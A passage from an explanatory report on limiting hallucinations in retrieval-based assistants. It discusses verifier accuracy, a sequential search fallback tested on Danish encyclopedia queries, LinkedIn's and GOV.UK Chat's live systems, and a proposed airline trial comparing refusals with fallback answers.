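After rewriting, the final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier rejected. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were real errors, including 17 that the rewriting had introduced. The verifier was also inconsistent. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the true hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Running a check several times would find more errors but would presumably also reject more sound claims.

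According to the study, the process reduced real errors in the final answers to 1.7%. That figure seems to leave out errors the verifier missed. When the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the verdicts, the estimated error rate was 3.2%. At that rate, about 28% of answers with ten accepted claims would contain at least one error, if errors occurred independently. The interval around the estimate is wide, from 0.7% to 6.7%, but even at the lower end, about 7% of such answers would contain an error.

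### Trying another search

A system can also change how it searches before it declines to answer. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, tested this on 1,000 real queries from the logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. Their system starts with a search that takes little compute and matches both keywords and meaning. If this returns nothing, a language model adds related terms to the query and the system searches again. If that fails too, a model writes an imaginary answer and the system looks for articles that resemble it, a method called HyDE. If all three searches return nothing, the system declines to answer.

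The faster search found documents for 72.2% of the queries. Compared with using HyDE for every query, running the searches in sequence cut the average time from 96 seconds to 66 and raised the quality score from 3.94 to 4.08 out of 5.

That score averages a judge's ratings for faithfulness and relevance and gives every unanswered query 1, the minimum, so it does not measure hallucination. If *c* is the share of queries answered and *q* the average quality of those answers, the score is 1 + *c*(*q* − 1). Using HyDE for every query produced answers to 86.4% of them, with an average quality of 4.41, which gives a score of 3.94. Quality hardly varied between search methods. If the sequence's answers were about as good as the others, the sequence must have answered between 90% and 94% of the queries to reach 4.08.

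Most of the improvement therefore came from answering more questions. Faithfulness had little room to improve because human raters scored it 4.78 out of 5 in a sample of 100 answers. The scoring also favours answering, even when a refusal would be right.

The sequence moves on only when a search returns no documents, so it wouldn't search again when the refund page doesn't give the destination, unless it also checked for sufficient context. Hussain and Nielbo tried moving on when a search returned fewer than two or three documents, but the quality score fell slightly.

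Their results also show that artificial test questions can mislead developers. Tests with questions written by a language model suggested that over 90% of queries needed a model's help with the search. The figure for real queries, which were often only a few keywords, was 27.8%.

### What live trials have measured

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best live experiment on a similar system, but the experiment did not measure hallucination. It randomly assigned users to an old or a new support assistant for two weeks. With the new assistant, the rate at which users resolved their questions without human support rose by 9.0 percentage points. The rate for cancellations rose by 4.8 points, and the assistant sent requests to the right place more often.

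Wang and colleagues changed the prompts, the search and the evaluation process together, so the trial can't show what any one of them contributed. They measured hallucination separately, on 100 past support conversations. A judge found unsupported claims in 4.8% to 6.2% of answers from simpler systems and in fewer than 0.1% from the new system. Even if the judge had found no problems in the 100 conversations, up to about 3% of conversations in general could still have them. Self-service is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a customer who believes a wrong answer may not ask for help.

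LinkedIn's fallbacks can pass users to human support when part of the system fails, and can restrict searches to a trusted set of documents when the main index becomes corrupted. Restricting searches cut recovery time from hours to minutes. But the trial didn't compare different fallbacks for an answer that fails a check.

The British government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, combines several of the methods above. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a model chooses from a set of response strategies for each question, and a further check examines the answer before the user sees it. When official guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer. The developers consider a partial answer or no answer better than misleading information, but they don't report a trial that compares the two approaches.

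The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) describes a pilot in which 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. Users were more satisfied with faster replies, but checking answers only after they are finished can make users wait longer. To show the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest, the team would have to redesign some of its safety checks.

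No published trial appears to have randomly assigned users in live use to get either a refusal or a fixed answer. Neither repair study asked readers whether the edited answers helped them, and Mulakkayala and colleagues say that without such evidence they can't recommend any of their three repairs.

The airline could run such a trial itself. When its check stopped an answer, the system would randomly show the passenger a refusal, a quotation from the page, or an approved answer where one existed. If 40% of passengers phoned after a refusal and a better fallback reduced that to 30%, the airline would need roughly 350 passengers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 135 of every 1,000 answers stopped, filling three groups would take about 7,800 questions. Staff would also have to ask a sample of passengers what they had understood, because a misleading quotation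 might reduce calls as much as a helpful one.
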